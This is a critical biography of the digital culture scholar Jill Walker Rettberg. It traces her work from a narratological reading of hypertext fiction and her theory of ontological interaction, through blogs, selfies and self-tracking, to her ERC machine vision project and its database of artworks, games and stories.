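# Jill Walker Rettberg: career and work, from hypertext fiction to AI-generated stories

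## Who is Jill Walker Rettberg, and what did her early work on hypertext fiction argue?

Jill Walker Rettberg (born 1971) is Professor of Digital Culture at the University of Bergen in Norway, where she co-directs the Center for Digital Narrative. She studies how people tell stories with computers, and her subjects have included experimental fiction on diskette, blogs, selfies and AI-generated stories. She published as Jill Walker before 2007.

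Her first conference paper, in 1999, was about hypertext fiction, stories made of linked text fragments whose order depends on the links the reader follows. Hypertext fiction is a kind of electronic literature, which is literary work made for the computer and dependent on it, so a printed novel converted to an e-book does not count. She used tools from narratology, the theoretical study of how people build and tell narratives.

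For that paper she chose Michael Joyce's *afternoon, a story* (1987), a classic of the form. The screen shows one short passage, or node, at a time. Readers can press the return key to go to a default next node, or click a word, with different words leading to different places. Where they can go next can also depend on what they have already seen. Peter, the main narrator, drove past a car accident in the morning and fears that the bodies on the grass were those of his ex-wife and son. One reader may follow him through the day from there, while another may soon reach a monologue by one of his colleagues without knowing who is speaking.

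### Training at Bergen

Rettberg comes from an Australian family and has lived mostly in Norway since she was eight, according to her research proposal *AI STORIES* (2023). She took her first research degree, a master's in comparative literature, at Bergen. Her thesis, *Hypertextual criticism* (Walker, 1998), compared three nonfiction web hypertexts about literature and film. These were works of criticism written as linked pages, and she had not yet turned to stories. She then spent a year on a project that built educational MOOs, text-based online worlds that several people share and move around in by typing.

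Her doctorate was in humanistic informatics, Bergen's name for the study of computing and digital media from within the humanities. Her supervisor was Espen Aarseth, whose book *Cybertext* (1997) had proposed a new category for works like *afternoon*. Aarseth called a text "ergodic" if the reader has to make a non-trivial effort to get through it. Choosing among links without knowing where they lead takes this kind of effort, unlike turning pages. Aarseth concluded that hypertext fictions are not narratives. They contain description and narration, as novels do, but also a third element, the reader's choices, which theories of narrative did not cover.

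### Finding the story in *afternoon*

In *Piecing together and tearing apart*, Walker (1999) applied narratology to hypertext fiction, although Aarseth's argument implied that it was unsuited to the form. She starts with a problem of definition. The narratologist Shlomith Rimmon-Kenan defines narrative fiction as the narration of a succession of fictional events, but *afternoon* has no fixed succession. Critics had therefore asked whether a hypertext can have a story at all, or whether it has many.

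Her first reading suggested that it has none. She clicked on words more or less at random, could not tell who was narrating, and gave up after an hour. Months later she read the instructions and found the default path, which she followed by answering "yes" to the opening question and then pressing return. It took her through a fairly conventional narrative in which Peter has lunch with his employer, Wert, worries about the accident, phones around for his ex-wife Lisa and son Andy, and goes back to the scene. Then the path stops, and the reader has to click a word to continue. With this minimal version in mind, she could fit other nodes around it and began to enjoy the jumps.

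To explain why that worked, Walker borrows a distinction from the French narratologist Gérard Genette. The *story* is the events in the order they supposedly happened, and the *narrative* is the text that relates them, in whatever order. When the two orders differ but the reader can still tell where an event belongs, Genette calls it an anachrony, as in a flashback that opens with "she remembered last summer". When nothing allows the reader to place the event in time, it is an achrony. Walker finds that the departures in *afternoon* are very often anachronies, which Joyce usually marks clearly, although one might expect hypertext to consist mostly of achronies because a node can follow several different nodes.

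Walker supports her argument by reading the default path closely, node by node. An early node contains only a scrap of dialogue and the narrator's thoughts, but its mention of an ex-wife identifies the narrator as Peter, the only character who has one. The next node mentions heat, humidity and a restaurant. A description of bodies on a lawn then interrupts the lunch. A few nodes later, Peter remarks that he has lunched with Wert over three summers, which returns the reader to the table and shows that the accident was a flashback. Near the end, Peter finds the offices closed because it is past five o'clock. Walker uses such markers to reconstruct a timetable: the accident in the morning, lunch at noon, telephone calls and the visit to the site in the afternoon, and a call to Lolly, a psychologist, after five. She sorts the remaining nodes around it into Peter's memories, his musings, sequences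 narrated by three women, and an outer layer of comment on the work itself.

The second half of the paper undoes some of this. Most nodes are in the first person, and the narrator changes without warning. Walker worked out one change from a remark about religion. In one node Wert tells the narrator that he is a Lutheran, and in a later node the narrator says that Peter reported Wert telling him this. The earlier narrator must therefore be Peter, and the later one somebody else. In the outer layer, a narrator called Michael Joyce argues with Lolly, who accuses him of offering only an illusion of choice. Their argument continues into a node that is also part of Peter's therapy session, so the same words have two possible speakers.

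The paper makes one addition to Genette's theory, and it concerns repetition. Genette compares how often an event happens with how often the text tells it. Walker adds how often the reader reads it. A refrain in a printed book is told and read several times, but a node that the links keep returning to is told once and read many times. Its meaning can change with each visit because the reader has learned more in between. Joyce exploits the reader's expectation of returning to familiar nodes. A node titled "false beginning" looks like the opening node, "begin", but the words "winter" and "yesterday" have changed places and the sun rises at five instead of setting. A reader who mistakes it for the opening and skims past it comes close to reading once what the text tells twice.

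So *afternoon* has a story, but an incomplete one. Another critic, J. Yellowlees Douglas, had reported a satisfying sense of closure on her fourth reading. Walker doubts that a work whose nodes always remain open to rereading can offer such closure, and she warns that she and Douglas had both looked for features of traditional literature. She writes that forcing *afternoon* into ready-made moulds misses what is new about it.

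The reading is persuasive about the markers, which anyone with a copy can check, but less decisive against Aarseth. Walker got her story by following the one route that Joyce had laid out in nearly chronological order, and she acknowledges that she had to give up her choice as a reader to do it. She also points out that readers of printed novels build and revise a story in much the same way, and that having to press buttons only makes readers notice it. Aarseth could accept all this and reply that interpreting a text and finding a way through it are different kinds of work. The paper does establish that having to find a way through a text does not make narratology useless for interpreting it.

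Walker presented the paper in Darmstadt in February 1999, at the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) Hypertext conference. It was her first conference talk, and the paper won the first Ted Nelson Newcomer Award. She returned as a keynote speaker in 2023, according to her University of Bergen staff page.

### When the reader becomes a character

During her doctorate, her focus moved from the order of events to the position of the reader. In *Do You Think You're Part of This?* (2000), an essay on the word "you" in electronic literature and games, she argued that some forms of direct address push readers into a performance they have not chosen. When a novel says that "you" open a door, you can decline to imagine it, but in a digital work you may have to carry out the action before anything else happens. Scholars of digital storytelling later drew on the essay, including in work on the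 video game *Dear Esther*.

Walker (2003), in *Fiction and interaction*, her doctoral thesis, made this position its whole subject. It deals with works in which the user is a character in the fictional world, and asks what kind of interaction such works allow. (Some accounts date the thesis to 2004. The university archive gives 2003, as does Rettberg's own research proposal, and at least one reader had finished it by the first week of January 2004.)

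The thesis is based on the theory of make-believe that the American philosopher Kendall Walton set out in 1990. For Walton, a fiction is anything whose social function is to serve as a prop in a game of make-believe. When children agree that tree stumps are bears, the stumps are props, and a stump behind a bush makes it true in the game that a bear is hiding there. Novels and paintings work in the same way. Walton uses the term "depiction" for cases where the viewer's own perception is part of the game. Someone looking at a painted ship imagines that their act of looking is an act of looking at a ship.

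*Performing Fictions* (2003), a companion paper, summarizes Walker's argument that interacting with a work, like looking at it, can be a form of depiction. She reasons that users imagine both their perception and their handling of the work to be fictional as well as actual. A single hand movement then takes place in both the actual and the fictional world, which she calls an ontological fusion of the two. Her thesis uses the term "ontological interaction" for interaction that includes the user in the fictional world.

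Her example is *Masterclass*, an interactive artwork by Bino and Cool with a sadomasochistic theme, in which the visitor uses a whip. Montfort (2004) quotes her passage about it in *Clicking a Mouse (and Cracking a Whip) in Two Worlds*. A visitor who steps into the area in front of the screen is actually a person looking at art in an exhibition, and fictionally a pupil in a master class. Walker takes from the literary theorist Thomas Pavel the idea of a dual structure, in which a fictional world lies over the actual one, and places the visitor where the two coincide. The whip is the prop, and swinging it is both a real movement and the act by which the visitor accepts a part in the fiction.

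Scholars of new media were then arguing over whether games and other interactive works are narratives. Walton's theory counts a work as fiction if it invites make-believe, so a critic can use it to analyse the user's part in the work without settling that argument. The theory also let Walker write about material that literary critics had mostly ignored: web dramas that collect personal details by e-mail, digital hoaxes, and crude games about Osama bin Laden meant more to make a political point than to challenge a player.

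### Who is in control?

Walker doubted that interactive work gives power to the user, a belief behind much of the enthusiasm for it. *Online Caroline*, one of the works discussed in the thesis, shows why. This web drama, made by Rob Bevan and Tim Wright in 2000, runs for 24 episodes, at most one a day. Caroline, a fictional young woman with a webcam, e-mails each reader and asks for personal details and advice. Meanwhile, her boyfriend David draws her into a sinister experiment with her diet.

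In *How I Was Played by Online Caroline*, a separate essay on the drama, Walker (2005) describes a simple test. She first signed up as herself and told the site that she had a daughter. The next morning Caroline wrote that she had been going on about not liking children before learning that her friend was a parent. Walker then signed up again as Jack, a childless bachelor, and received nearly the same e-mail, with the remark about children adjusted. Later, when Caroline asked what to do about some stolen parcels of David's, Walker advised her as Jack to tell David and as Jill to leave him. She saw the same reply on the web page both times, and in both e-mails the next day Caroline wrote that she loved David and meant to be honest with him.

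The program prompts the user for input and then continues as planned regardless of the answer, which the thesis examiners called "fake interactivity." According to their summary, Walker concluded that answering still serves a purpose because it draws the user into the fictional world.

She goes further and argues that the drama controls the reader. Caroline complains if the reader stays away. In one e-mail she says that David now believes the reader is interested in his theories, because the reader has looked at the page about him again. At the end, the company behind the experiment thanks the reader for not getting in its way. Walker came away feeling like an accomplice, and she closes the essay with "You don't play a simulation. It plays you." She explains convincingly how the drama makes a reader feel guilty. She offers less evidence for her suggestion that a reader's unnoticed clicks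 affect the plot more than the deliberate answers. The essay describes no run in which the reader kept away from David's page, and the e-mail about it may be another adjustment to the wording that leaves the plot unchanged.

### Objections

The examining committee included Marie-Laure Ryan, a leading theorist of narrative in digital media whose distinction between narrative and fiction Walker had used. Walker quotes from the committee's report in *phd thesis online*. The committee thought she might have found the strongest field of application for Walton's theory, because a novel is a "game of make-believe" only metaphorically, whereas users of the works she studied really perform actions, and many of those works really are games.

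The report also listed seven criticisms, some of which Walker mentioned in a blog post the day she read it. One was that she had twice stated that games are not narratives but still used a narratological approach. Another was that she had left out phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. The first is an inconsistency only if narratology applies only to narratives, a question she had already encountered with *afternoon*. The second seems more serious, since the thesis depends heavily on what it is like to use these works.

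Nick Montfort, a scholar and writer of interactive fiction, found the idea of fusion productive but wanted to know what difference it makes. Would users respond differently to two programs that had the same consequences in the fictional world and differed only in whether the interaction used fusion? Walker's method cannot answer this question, because her evidence consists of her own responses to works that differ in many ways at once. In the discussion below the post, Montfort also observed that fusion can vary from one act to the next within a single work. For example, the owner of a Tamagotchi, a virtual pet, does not really feed anything by pressing its buttons, but really does attend to it round the clock.

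People who made such works joined the discussion. A designer of the virtual-pet programs *Dogz* and *Catz* agreed that fusion is more than a gimmick, but said that filling in web forms had spoiled the effect of *Online Caroline*. Tim Wright, its lead writer, replied that the team had used only pages that Caroline could plausibly have built. He was more troubled that the further the team blurred the line between fiction and life, the more people seemed not to know where it was, though he said some of them may have been teasing the author.

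## What did she study and publish between the doctorate and her first ERC grant?

Bergen hired Walker as an associate professor after her doctorate. She had been studying works such as *afternoon*, which came on a diskette, and *Online Caroline*, which used e-mails but had one website and one team of makers. In 2004 she began to study stories that were not confined to a single disk, site or author. Over the following years she wrote about blogs, an online game, selfies and self-tracking. Her first project funded by the European Research Council (ERC) began in 2018.

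### Stories in pieces

She called her new subject "distributed narrative". Her essay *Distributed Narrative* (2005) began as a talk to the Association of Internet Researchers in September 2004. Some artists use several media to build one total artwork, but she argues that distributed narratives "explode the work altogether" and spread the pieces across media, through the network and sometimes into the places where people live.

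Walker sorts them by reworking the dramatic unities, the rule derived from Aristotle that a play should show one action, in one place, within about a day. A narrative can be distributed in time, so that nobody can take it in at one sitting. It can be distributed in space, across several locations or media. Its authorship can also be distributed, when a story emerges from many contributors. *Online Caroline* was already distributed in time and space. *Implementation*, a novel on stickers by Nick Montfort and Scott Rettberg, is a more extreme case, and the blog post *Distributed Narratives* highlights it among Walker's examples. A passer-by could read one fragment on a lamp post without knowing that there are others.

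The same blogger had earlier disagreed with Walker in *We Isa Gang Now*. The blogger, who also studied stories told across media, accepted the three kinds of distribution but not Walker's conclusion that such works are "not unified, not things, not even, really, works". The blogger thought that a whole does emerge from the connections, and that storytellers need a core idea interesting enough for people to follow it from one medium to another for months or years.

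Walker and the critic seem to mean different things by unity. Walker's unities concern when, where and from whom readers get the pieces. The critic was thinking more of the world of the story, which can hold together even if its pieces arrive separately. Walker had found something similar when she pieced together Peter's day in *afternoon*. *Implementation* also has a title and two named authors, so it is hard to deny that it is a work. Her claim fits better where many strangers contribute and nobody plans the result. Walker (2005) presented the theory as unfinished, writing in *distributed narrative*, a web page that tracked the project, that she was still searching for the right concepts and questions.

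*Feral Hypertext* (2005), a conference paper from the same year, extends the argument from stories to hypertext in general. It compares hypertext before the web to a domesticated species bred in captivity, and argues that some breeds have since gone feral, so people used to farming hypertext now have to think more like hunter-gatherers. In *what is feral hypertext*, a plainer explanation on her blog, she likened bans on Facebook at universities and the blocking of blogs in China to Australia's rabbit-proof fence. She wrote that neither would work because top-down control was a thing of the past. That was too confident, since a few companies now run the ranking systems that determine much of what people see online, and governments still block websites.

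### Thinking in public

Walker's own research blog, jill/txt, was an example of feral hypertext. She had started it in October 2000, which made her one of the earliest academic bloggers. By February 2002 Lisbeth Klastrup, who belonged to the same circle of mostly Scandinavian researchers, was calling her "the mother-blogger".

Rettberg used her blog as research material in *Blogging thoughts* (2002), which she wrote with Torill Mortensen, a fellow researcher of online games who had begun blogging soon after her. They knew of no published research on blogs, so they relied on their own experience and acknowledged that they had no distance from their subject. Both had begun blogging to stay focused on their research while online. Mortensen also used her blog to explain her project to the role-players she wanted to study, and found that a long-running online presence won their trust more easily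 than a university affiliation did.

The paper argues that the form in which people write affects how they think. A blog consists of short, dated posts, which the writer usually fills with links and publishes at once, so it preserves half-formed ideas in the order they came, whereas a scholarly article presents only the finished argument. One piece of evidence was Walker's own change of software. She had used Blogger, a web service with a browser button that let her comment instantly on the page she was reading. When she moved to Tinderbox, a note-taking program on her own computer, a friend told her that he missed her quick little remarks. She attributed the change in her posts partly to the larger writing space, which encouraged her to write more.

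The anecdote supports the claim that a tool can change what somebody writes. It is harder to establish whether a tool changes how they think, and the impressions of two bloggers are not enough to settle that. Mortensen and Walker do limit their claim, as they do not suggest that blogging will change their journal articles.

Academic careers depend on original ideas, and Mortensen and Walker also address the worry that blogging gives those ideas away early. They reply that a post in a public archive protects an idea better than a conversation over coffee at a conference. This is true only if other scholars are willing to credit a blog post, and few academics wrote blogs in 2002.

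One of their examples concerns Henry Jenkins, a well-known media scholar at MIT, who published a short article as they were finishing the paper. It praised bloggers but compared online diarists to cockroaches after a nuclear war. Offended bloggers criticised it in detail, and by 16 February it was the second most linked page on Blogdex, an index of links between blogs. Jenkins had the editor remove the phrase and, because he had no blog, let a student publish his e-mails about the affair on hers. Mortensen and Walker observe that this reversed the usual relationship, since the people under study were now analysing the scholar.

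### A definition with readers' comments

In 2003 Walker wrote the entry on "weblog" for the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Narrative Theory*. She publicly posted an unfinished version under the title *first draft is full of holes* and asked for feedback. *final version of weblog definition* includes both the June draft and the August revision.

All three versions begin by describing a weblog's form, a frequently updated website of dated entries with the newest first. Some readers wanted more about style and about blogs as soapboxes. Walker added both in June but kept the opening on form because she thought it important. The mention of soapboxes was gone again after the encyclopedia's editors had commented. The August text gained a sentence saying that some entries are explicitly or implicitly fictional, although readers expect non-fiction. Walker had wanted to include fiction in June but could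 not fit it into the 500 words allowed.

The definition treats blogs as a kind of narrative. They are serial and cumulative, like diaries and novels told in letters, but end only when the writer tires of writing. Many entries are small stories in themselves, and some blogs join them into a larger one. Julie Powell, for example, narrated her life as she cooked her way through Julia Child's cookbook. Another blogger ended each story about living in Sweden with a Swedish word and its translation.

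One blogger found the definition too dry. Another, in a post also called *Final Version of Weblog Definition*, had objected to the word "personal" and to the attention she gave to diaries over blogs that filter links or serve a community, though he conceded that her emphasis probably suited readers of an encyclopedia of narrative theory. His objection has some force, because Walker kept the word but dropped the first draft's mention of companies, groups and communities. In *weblog definition published*, she reported that the entry had appeared in 2005 on a single page, page 45. By then many people had used the online version, including Norwegian students who had to review a blog for a web design course.

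In *Blogging from Inside the Ivory Tower* (2006), a book chapter, she described how blogging became harder as she went from doctoral student to established academic. She distinguished three kinds of academic blog. Public intellectuals write for large audiences, and their blogs are a large part of their reputation. Research logs are online versions of a scholar's notebook. Pseudonymous blogs about academic life let their writers complain about their employers more safely. She found that the main benefit of blogging for her own research was social. Melissa Gregg, a scholar of media and work, built on these categories in 2009 and described academic blogs as a subcultural form that young academics favoured while forming a professional identity.

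### Promotion, teaching and visiting posts

Rettberg became full Professor of Digital Culture in 2009. In a 2013 blog post, *my professor application*, she recalled that she had been too nervous to blog about applying, in case the jury turned her down. In Norway, an associate professor with a permanent post can apply for promotion without waiting for a professorship to become vacant, but needs published work equivalent to a second doctorate. Rettberg had never seen an application, so she modelled hers on the binders that American academics prepare for tenure. She submitted sections on research, teaching and outreach, with five copies each of ten publications and two books.

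No other Norwegian university had digital culture as a separate field, so Bergen sent Rettberg's application for promotion to media scholars in Oslo, and an international jury approved it. Four years later she put the application documents and the jury's report online because the process was still so closed. She was willing to publish unfinished ideas, the practice discussed in *Blogging thoughts*, but she did not publish her application while it was under review.

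Her University of Bergen page lists her as teaching on the bachelor's and master's programmes in digital culture from 2004 to 2023, although she had already taught a course in autumn 2003. She developed courses on games, electronic literature, digital art, social media and web design. In autumn 2004, while she was working out her ideas about distributed narrative, she taught a course on digital media aesthetics that covered the same subject.

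She also held visiting posts abroad, including one at the Royal Melbourne Institute of Technology. In *January in Chicago* (2007), she announced that she and Scott Rettberg would spend January 2008 in the English department of the University of Illinois at Chicago. She spent a sabbatical semester at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and complained in *I'm a visiting scholar at MIT this semester* that most seminars took place after school hours, so parents had to arrange child care.

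Rettberg was a visiting scholar at the University of Chicago in 2022, when her ERC project was already under way. In *visiting scholar at the university of chicago*, she explained that she had chosen its Center for Applied AI, which is part of a business school, because it worked on solutions to algorithmic bias. She thought scholars in the humanities and social sciences had said a lot about the problems with algorithmic bias but less about how to fix them.

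### The three books

*Blogging* (2008) places blogs in the history of communication, from oral storytelling through print to the web. Rettberg argues that they are part of a shift from mass media, in which a few producers address a large audience, to media in which ordinary people publish and answer one another. She covers blogs as journalism, narrative and advertising. A second edition came out in 2014, and the book has been translated into Korean and Polish.

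Reviewers liked the way she wrote. Wilson Lowrey credited her eight years of blogging for the book's "breezy, matter-of-fact manner" and judged the book accessible to undergraduates but deep enough for graduate courses. Elena Maceviciute praised the second edition's theoretical and critical attitude. Sybil Nolan thought Rettberg had recognised that blogging is more about humans than metrics.

*Digital Culture, Play, and Identity: A World of Warcraft Reader* (2008) continues Rettberg's earlier interests. She edited it with Hilde Corneliussen, a Norwegian researcher of gender and technology. *World of Warcraft* is an online role-playing game in which very many people share one fictional world. As a whole, the collection makes a case for treating such a game as a culture and studying it from the inside. The contributors played it themselves and wrote about subjects such as its economy, its ideas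 of gender and the names that players choose. Mortensen and Walker had defended the same kind of participation in their paper on blogs. Rettberg's own chapter examines how quests, the tasks that the game sets its players, rely on deferral and on repetition, which had also interested her in *afternoon*.

The third book grew out of her earlier work on self-representation, or how people depict themselves. Her publication list, *my publications*, includes a 2005 paper on the "digital aestheticisation of oneself" and a 2009 article on how social media represent people's lives. In *hot and cold flashes*, a post from her 2008 stay in Chicago, she mentioned revising a paper on self-portraits in blogs and elsewhere.

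*Seeing Ourselves Through Technology* (2014), which is free to download, distinguishes three modes of self-representation: written (such as blogs), visual (such as selfies) and quantitative (numbers people collect about themselves, such as step counts from a wearable device). Rettberg argues that these modes need to be studied together to understand social media as a whole. A runner, for instance, might write a post about a race, take a selfie at the finish and share a map with the time and distance. Someone who studied only the selfie would miss most of what the runner shared.

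The quantitative mode is the most original and most debatable part of the book. A blogger chooses every word, whereas someone wearing a step counter records only what its maker chose to measure and may never show anyone the figures. Calling this self-representation makes sense if people also use such data to see themselves, as the book's title suggests. The social media researcher Crystal Abidin reviewed the book for *Mobile Media & Communication* in 2016, and teachers at more than 100 universities have put it on their reading lists, according to the database Open Syllabus.

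### Work for a wider public

Rettberg won the Meltzer Foundation's prize for research dissemination in 2006, according to her university, though some accounts give 2005. She helped write an official Norwegian report on obstacles to digital growth, which came out in 2013, and later sat on the national Privacy Commission, which reported in 2022. Arts Council Norway appointed her to its research and development committee, and from 2019 to 2023 she was on the Research Council of Norway's board for the humanities and social sciences.

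In 2016 she began telling "research stories", brief explanations of scholarly ideas, on Snapchat, an app where people post pictures and short videos that normally disappear after a day. She saved some of the stories on YouTube. The *Chronicle of Higher Education* wrote about them that April, and in June 2017 the journal *Kairos* gave her its John Lovas award, a prize for academic blogging. One of the stories, *How Snapchat Uses Your Face*, was about the app's own technology. By then she was also writing a chapter about how people adapt their selfies to machine vision, computer technologies that register, analyse or generate images.

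## How did she come to lead a machine vision project and a research centre?

Rettberg thought of a machine vision project while writing *Seeing Ourselves Through Technology*. She noticed that selfies had become more than self-portraits. Apps altered them with filters and ran them through facial recognition, and people had begun holding a camera up to their faces to unlock a phone or get money from a bank account. The University of Bergen's grant announcement, *€2 million to study the cultural effects of machine vision*, reports her view that this change was as vast as the one brought by the printing press or linear perspective, the Renaissance technique for showing depth on a flat surface.

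In *Machine Vision*, the book that came out of the project, Rettberg (2023) preferred the term "machine vision" to "computer vision" because she wanted to include older ways of seeing with technology. Her history begins with an 8,000-year-old mirror of polished obsidian. The mirror does not quite fit her own account of the term, since she writes that machine vision technologies store what they register as data that a computer can process, which a mirror does not do.

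The newer technologies often need no picture. A self-driving car can steer by sensor data without turning the data into an image for anyone to look at. Rettberg uses the filmmaker Harun Farocki's distinction between representational images, which mainly show something, and operational images, which mainly do something. A passport photograph is both, because an officer can look at it and an automatic gate can compare stored data about the face with data from its own camera.

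### The project and its team

The European Research Council gave *Machine Vision in Everyday Life* about €2 million through a Consolidator grant, which is meant for mid-career researchers. Rettberg had planned the project for five years, but it ran for six, from 1 August 2018 to 31 July 2024.

The project's main question was how everyday machine vision affects the way ordinary people understand themselves and the world. *What Machine Vision Does*, the final report by Rettberg, Gunderson and colleagues, divides this into three questions. The first is which kinds of agency (the capacity to act and make a difference) grow or shrink when people use these technologies. The second is whether people who can edit images as data come to see the world and themselves as malleable. The third is which values and biases the technologies carry.

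Three doctoral students each covered one kind of creative work. Linda Kronman, a Finnish media artist, studied digital art. Ragnhild Solberg, a former schoolteacher, studied games. Marianne Gunderson, who had a master's in gender studies, studied science fiction and other narratives. Gabriele de Seta, a sociologist, joined as a postdoctoral researcher in 2020 and did ethnographic research in Hong Kong, Taiwan and online. He wrote about deepfakes, QR codes and the Chinese AI industry.

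The team also curated an exhibition at Bergen's University Museum in 2021 and ran live action role-playing games, including one set at the inventor Charles Babbage's soirées in the 1840s. Kronman and Andreas Zingerle made *Suspicious Behaviour*, an artwork that puts visitors in the position of the rarely seen clickworkers who label images for AI surveillance systems.

### Five hundred works

The team's largest joint effort was a database of 500 works: 190 digital artworks, 77 games and 233 narratives, mostly films, novels and television series. *Representations of machine vision technologies in artworks, games and narratives* (Rettberg, Kronman and colleagues, 2022) describes how they built it. A work qualified if it used or represented at least one of 26 technologies, from microscopes to deepfakes, and treated machine vision as a theme. The researchers searched catalogues such as IMDb and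 the games shop Steam for the names of the technologies, went to exhibitions, and looked for other works by artists and authors they had already found. They included at most three works by any one artist, and stopped looking for examples of a technology when new ones added little.

They recorded each work's year, country, technologies and topics, and the attitudes it expressed towards machine vision, such as "creepy", "helpful" or "wondrous". They also described 778 characters by species, gender, race or ethnicity, age and sexuality.

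Recording what happens between people and machines was harder. An early version of the database had one set of labels for the "operators" of a technology and another for the people "watched" through it. This assumed that machine vision is always a tool one person uses to look at another. Solberg and Gunderson proposed describing every participant with verbs instead, ending in "-ing" for what the participant does and "-ed" for what happens to it.

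The team applied these verbs to what they called machine vision situations. *Machine vision situations* (Gunderson, Solberg and colleagues, 2024) defines one as a moment when a machine vision technology comes into play and affects events. It may be a scene in a film or an entire artwork. The database contains 874 such situations.

Two come from Annalee Newitz's short story *Drones Don't Kill People*, which an intelligent surveillance drone narrates. A corporation working for the Turkish government sets a group of drones to watch a professor's family. They overhear the mother answering her daughter's question and pass on what they learn. The corporation then orders them to kill the family. The entries by Gunderson and colleagues assign these verbs:

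| Participant | The drones listen | The drones attack |
|---|---|---|
| Corporation | subcontracting, employing, surveilling, deciding | subcontracting, employing, deciding, ordering |
| Drones | spying, recording, interpreting, selecting, debating | obeying, deciding, killing, watching, recording |
| Professor's wife | answering, explaining, revealing | killed |
| Professor's daughter | questioning | evading, watching, screaming, killed, recorded |
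| Professor and son | (no entry) | killed |

A single label such as "tool" would be too crude for the drones in this entry, which obey an order and also make decisions. The choice of verbs also depends heavily on who is choosing. The drones do the watching, but the researchers assigned "surveilling" to the corporation because it decides what to do with the information. Another reader might reasonably have assigned the word to both.

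When the researchers reread the story for their article, they found a third situation they had missed. The drones, left with nothing to do, come across pictures of drones with faces painted on them and become interested in what they are. Gunderson and colleagues call this the true turning point of the story.

They hoped the method would help with questions such as who is responsible when police arrest the wrong person because of a facial recognition error. Putting people and machines on the same level is useful for describing what the officers, the software and its makers each did. But anyone who wants to assign blame for the arrest has to separate them again, because blame also depends on what each of them knew and was obliged to check.

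### What the database can support

The researchers tagged works together until they agreed on most labels, then worked alone and met again to discuss doubtful cases. They do not report how often they agreed. They openly treat most of the data as interpretation, which is sensible for labels like "creepy", but it means that counts of such labels partly reflect the team's own reactions.

Nearly 79 per cent of the selected works come from Europe and North America, and 80 per cent date from 2011 to 2021. To widen the range, the project hired ten students, half of them immigrants to Norway, to look for novels and films. It also hired Graziele Lautenschlaeger, a Brazilian artist and researcher, who found 20 Latin American works. Fan fiction remained scarce because its authors seldom mention machine vision in their tags or summaries.

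The team was looking for variety, so its totals cannot show how common something is in fiction generally. Comparisons within the collection are more informative. Rettberg and colleagues write in the final report that the works as a whole most often present machine vision as helpful, whereas the artworks most often present it as flawed. One explanation, from Kronman's research, is that many of the artists set out to expose bias in AI systems.

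The database is also an indirect way to study "ordinary people", because it contains what artists and writers imagined. The team justifies this approach on the grounds that fiction expresses responses to technology that rarely come up in rational debate. That is a good reason to study fiction, but learning how people actually live with these technologies takes fieldwork such as de Seta's, which covered far fewer settings.

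### Learning from a classifier's mistakes

Rettberg was learning the programming language R in 2022 when she read a paper by the anthropologist Anders Kristian Munk and two colleagues. They had used machine learning to find the cases an algorithm could not predict, on the theory that these would be worth interpreting closely. In her blog post *Using machine learning to find the unpredictable*, Rettberg explains that this appealed to her because the most common uses of machine vision in her own data were "to be honest, a bit boring", since people obviously use it to scan and analyse things.

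In *Algorithmic failure as a humanities methodology* (2022), a short commentary on Munk's paper, she tried the idea on the database. She combined the list of characters with the list of what they did in each situation, then trained a simple classifier to predict whether an action was active, such as "watching", or passive, such as "watched". The classifier used only information about the characters, not the plot.

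The classifier used k-nearest neighbours, a method that labels a new case by finding the most similar cases already labelled and choosing the most common label among them. If the characters attached to an action resemble those attached to passive actions, the classifier predicts "passive". When that prediction is wrong, the action departs from the pattern in the rest of the data.

Rettberg then compared the actions the classifier got right with those it got wrong. The predictable actions were generally unemotional and unambiguous, and the characters in them treated machine vision as a simple tool. The unpredictable ones were more ambivalent and emotionally loaded, and involved more complicated power relations between characters and technologies. She concluded that Munk's method also works on data about art and fiction, and without a complex neural network.

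Her reading of the failures makes sense. If a character's traits are enough to predict whether they watch or are watched, the situation probably follows a familiar pattern, and an exception gives a critic something to explain. But some failures may come from missing information, because the team had entered "Unknown" wherever a work left a character's race or sexuality unclear. Rettberg herself also judged how rich the cases were. A stronger test would be to give readers a mixture of correctly and incorrectly predicted actions, without saying which was which, and ask them which deserved a closer look.

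The method needs less proof when it is used to decide what to read next, because a bad suggestion wastes only a little time. Rettberg published her code so that others could try it on different data. Her larger aim is machine learning that supports interpretation, and she thinks that some of AI's ethical problems could be solved by paying more attention to its assumptions about knowledge.

### *Machine Vision*, the book

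Rettberg argues in the book that every technology for seeing more has blind spots of its own. She builds on the American theorist Donna Haraway, who in 1988 criticised "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". Somebody decides what data to collect for a satellite picture of a neighbourhood and how to process it, though the picture looks like an objective view from outside. Some well-known pictures of the whole Earth, cloudless and perfectly lit, are composites rather than single photographs.

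Rettberg also argues that machine vision is always part of what she calls an assemblage, in which people, technologies, laws and customs act together, so the same device can have different effects in different places. She argues against the simpler views that people fully control their tools and that technology determines how people live.

In one chapter, Rettberg applies this to Oak Park, just outside Chicago, where residents were debating cameras that automatically read licence plates. She lived in a Chicago suburb during her 2022 visit, and several people in Oak Park commented on her analysis. She connects the debate to the community's history, its local politics and its fear of crime. She notes that American police can combine licence plate data with hundreds of other sources under little regulation, although the country has no central gun registries. Norwegian privacy law makes most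 private smart surveillance illegal.

The comparison supports her claim that a camera's effects depend on its surroundings. It is less useful for showing which part of them matters most, since Norway and Illinois differ in crime, guns and policing as well as privacy law. Rettberg finds the general point hopeful, because people who cannot change a technology directly may still be able to change the rules and habits around it.

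Reviewers praised the book as an introduction. Johanna Drucker, a scholar of visual culture, called it "lively, information-rich" in a review also titled *Machine Vision*. According to Rettberg's page on *Machine Vision*, *Nature* named it one of its five "best science picks" in January 2024.

Michelsen (2024), in *Who Sees with Machines?*, found the book rich and well communicated but questioned whether it was as posthuman as Rettberg claimed. Posthumanism rejects the idea of the human as a master who uses everything else as a tool. Rettberg's introduction gives some basis for the doubt, since she calls machine vision "completely human" there because humans imagine, design and use it. Her main question, what these technologies do to human sight, also centres on humans. This seems to me a weakness only in the book's theory, since a general reader who wants to know about facial recognition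 will probably start from the human side anyway.

### The Center for Digital Narrative

In 2022 the Research Council of Norway chose Bergen's proposed Center for Digital Narrative (CDN) as one of its Centres of Research Excellence, with about €15 million for 2023 to 2033. The machine vision team moved into the center in July 2023.

CORDIS's *Machine Vision in Everyday Life*, a report in the European Union's database of research results, describes the project as a launch pad for the centre and two further grants. One grant went to de Seta for research on folklore about algorithms, and the other to Rettberg for AI STORIES, her project on the stories that language models generate. Rettberg says in CORDIS's *Seeing machine vision as more than a technology* that "we were ready" for the sudden public interest in generative AI.

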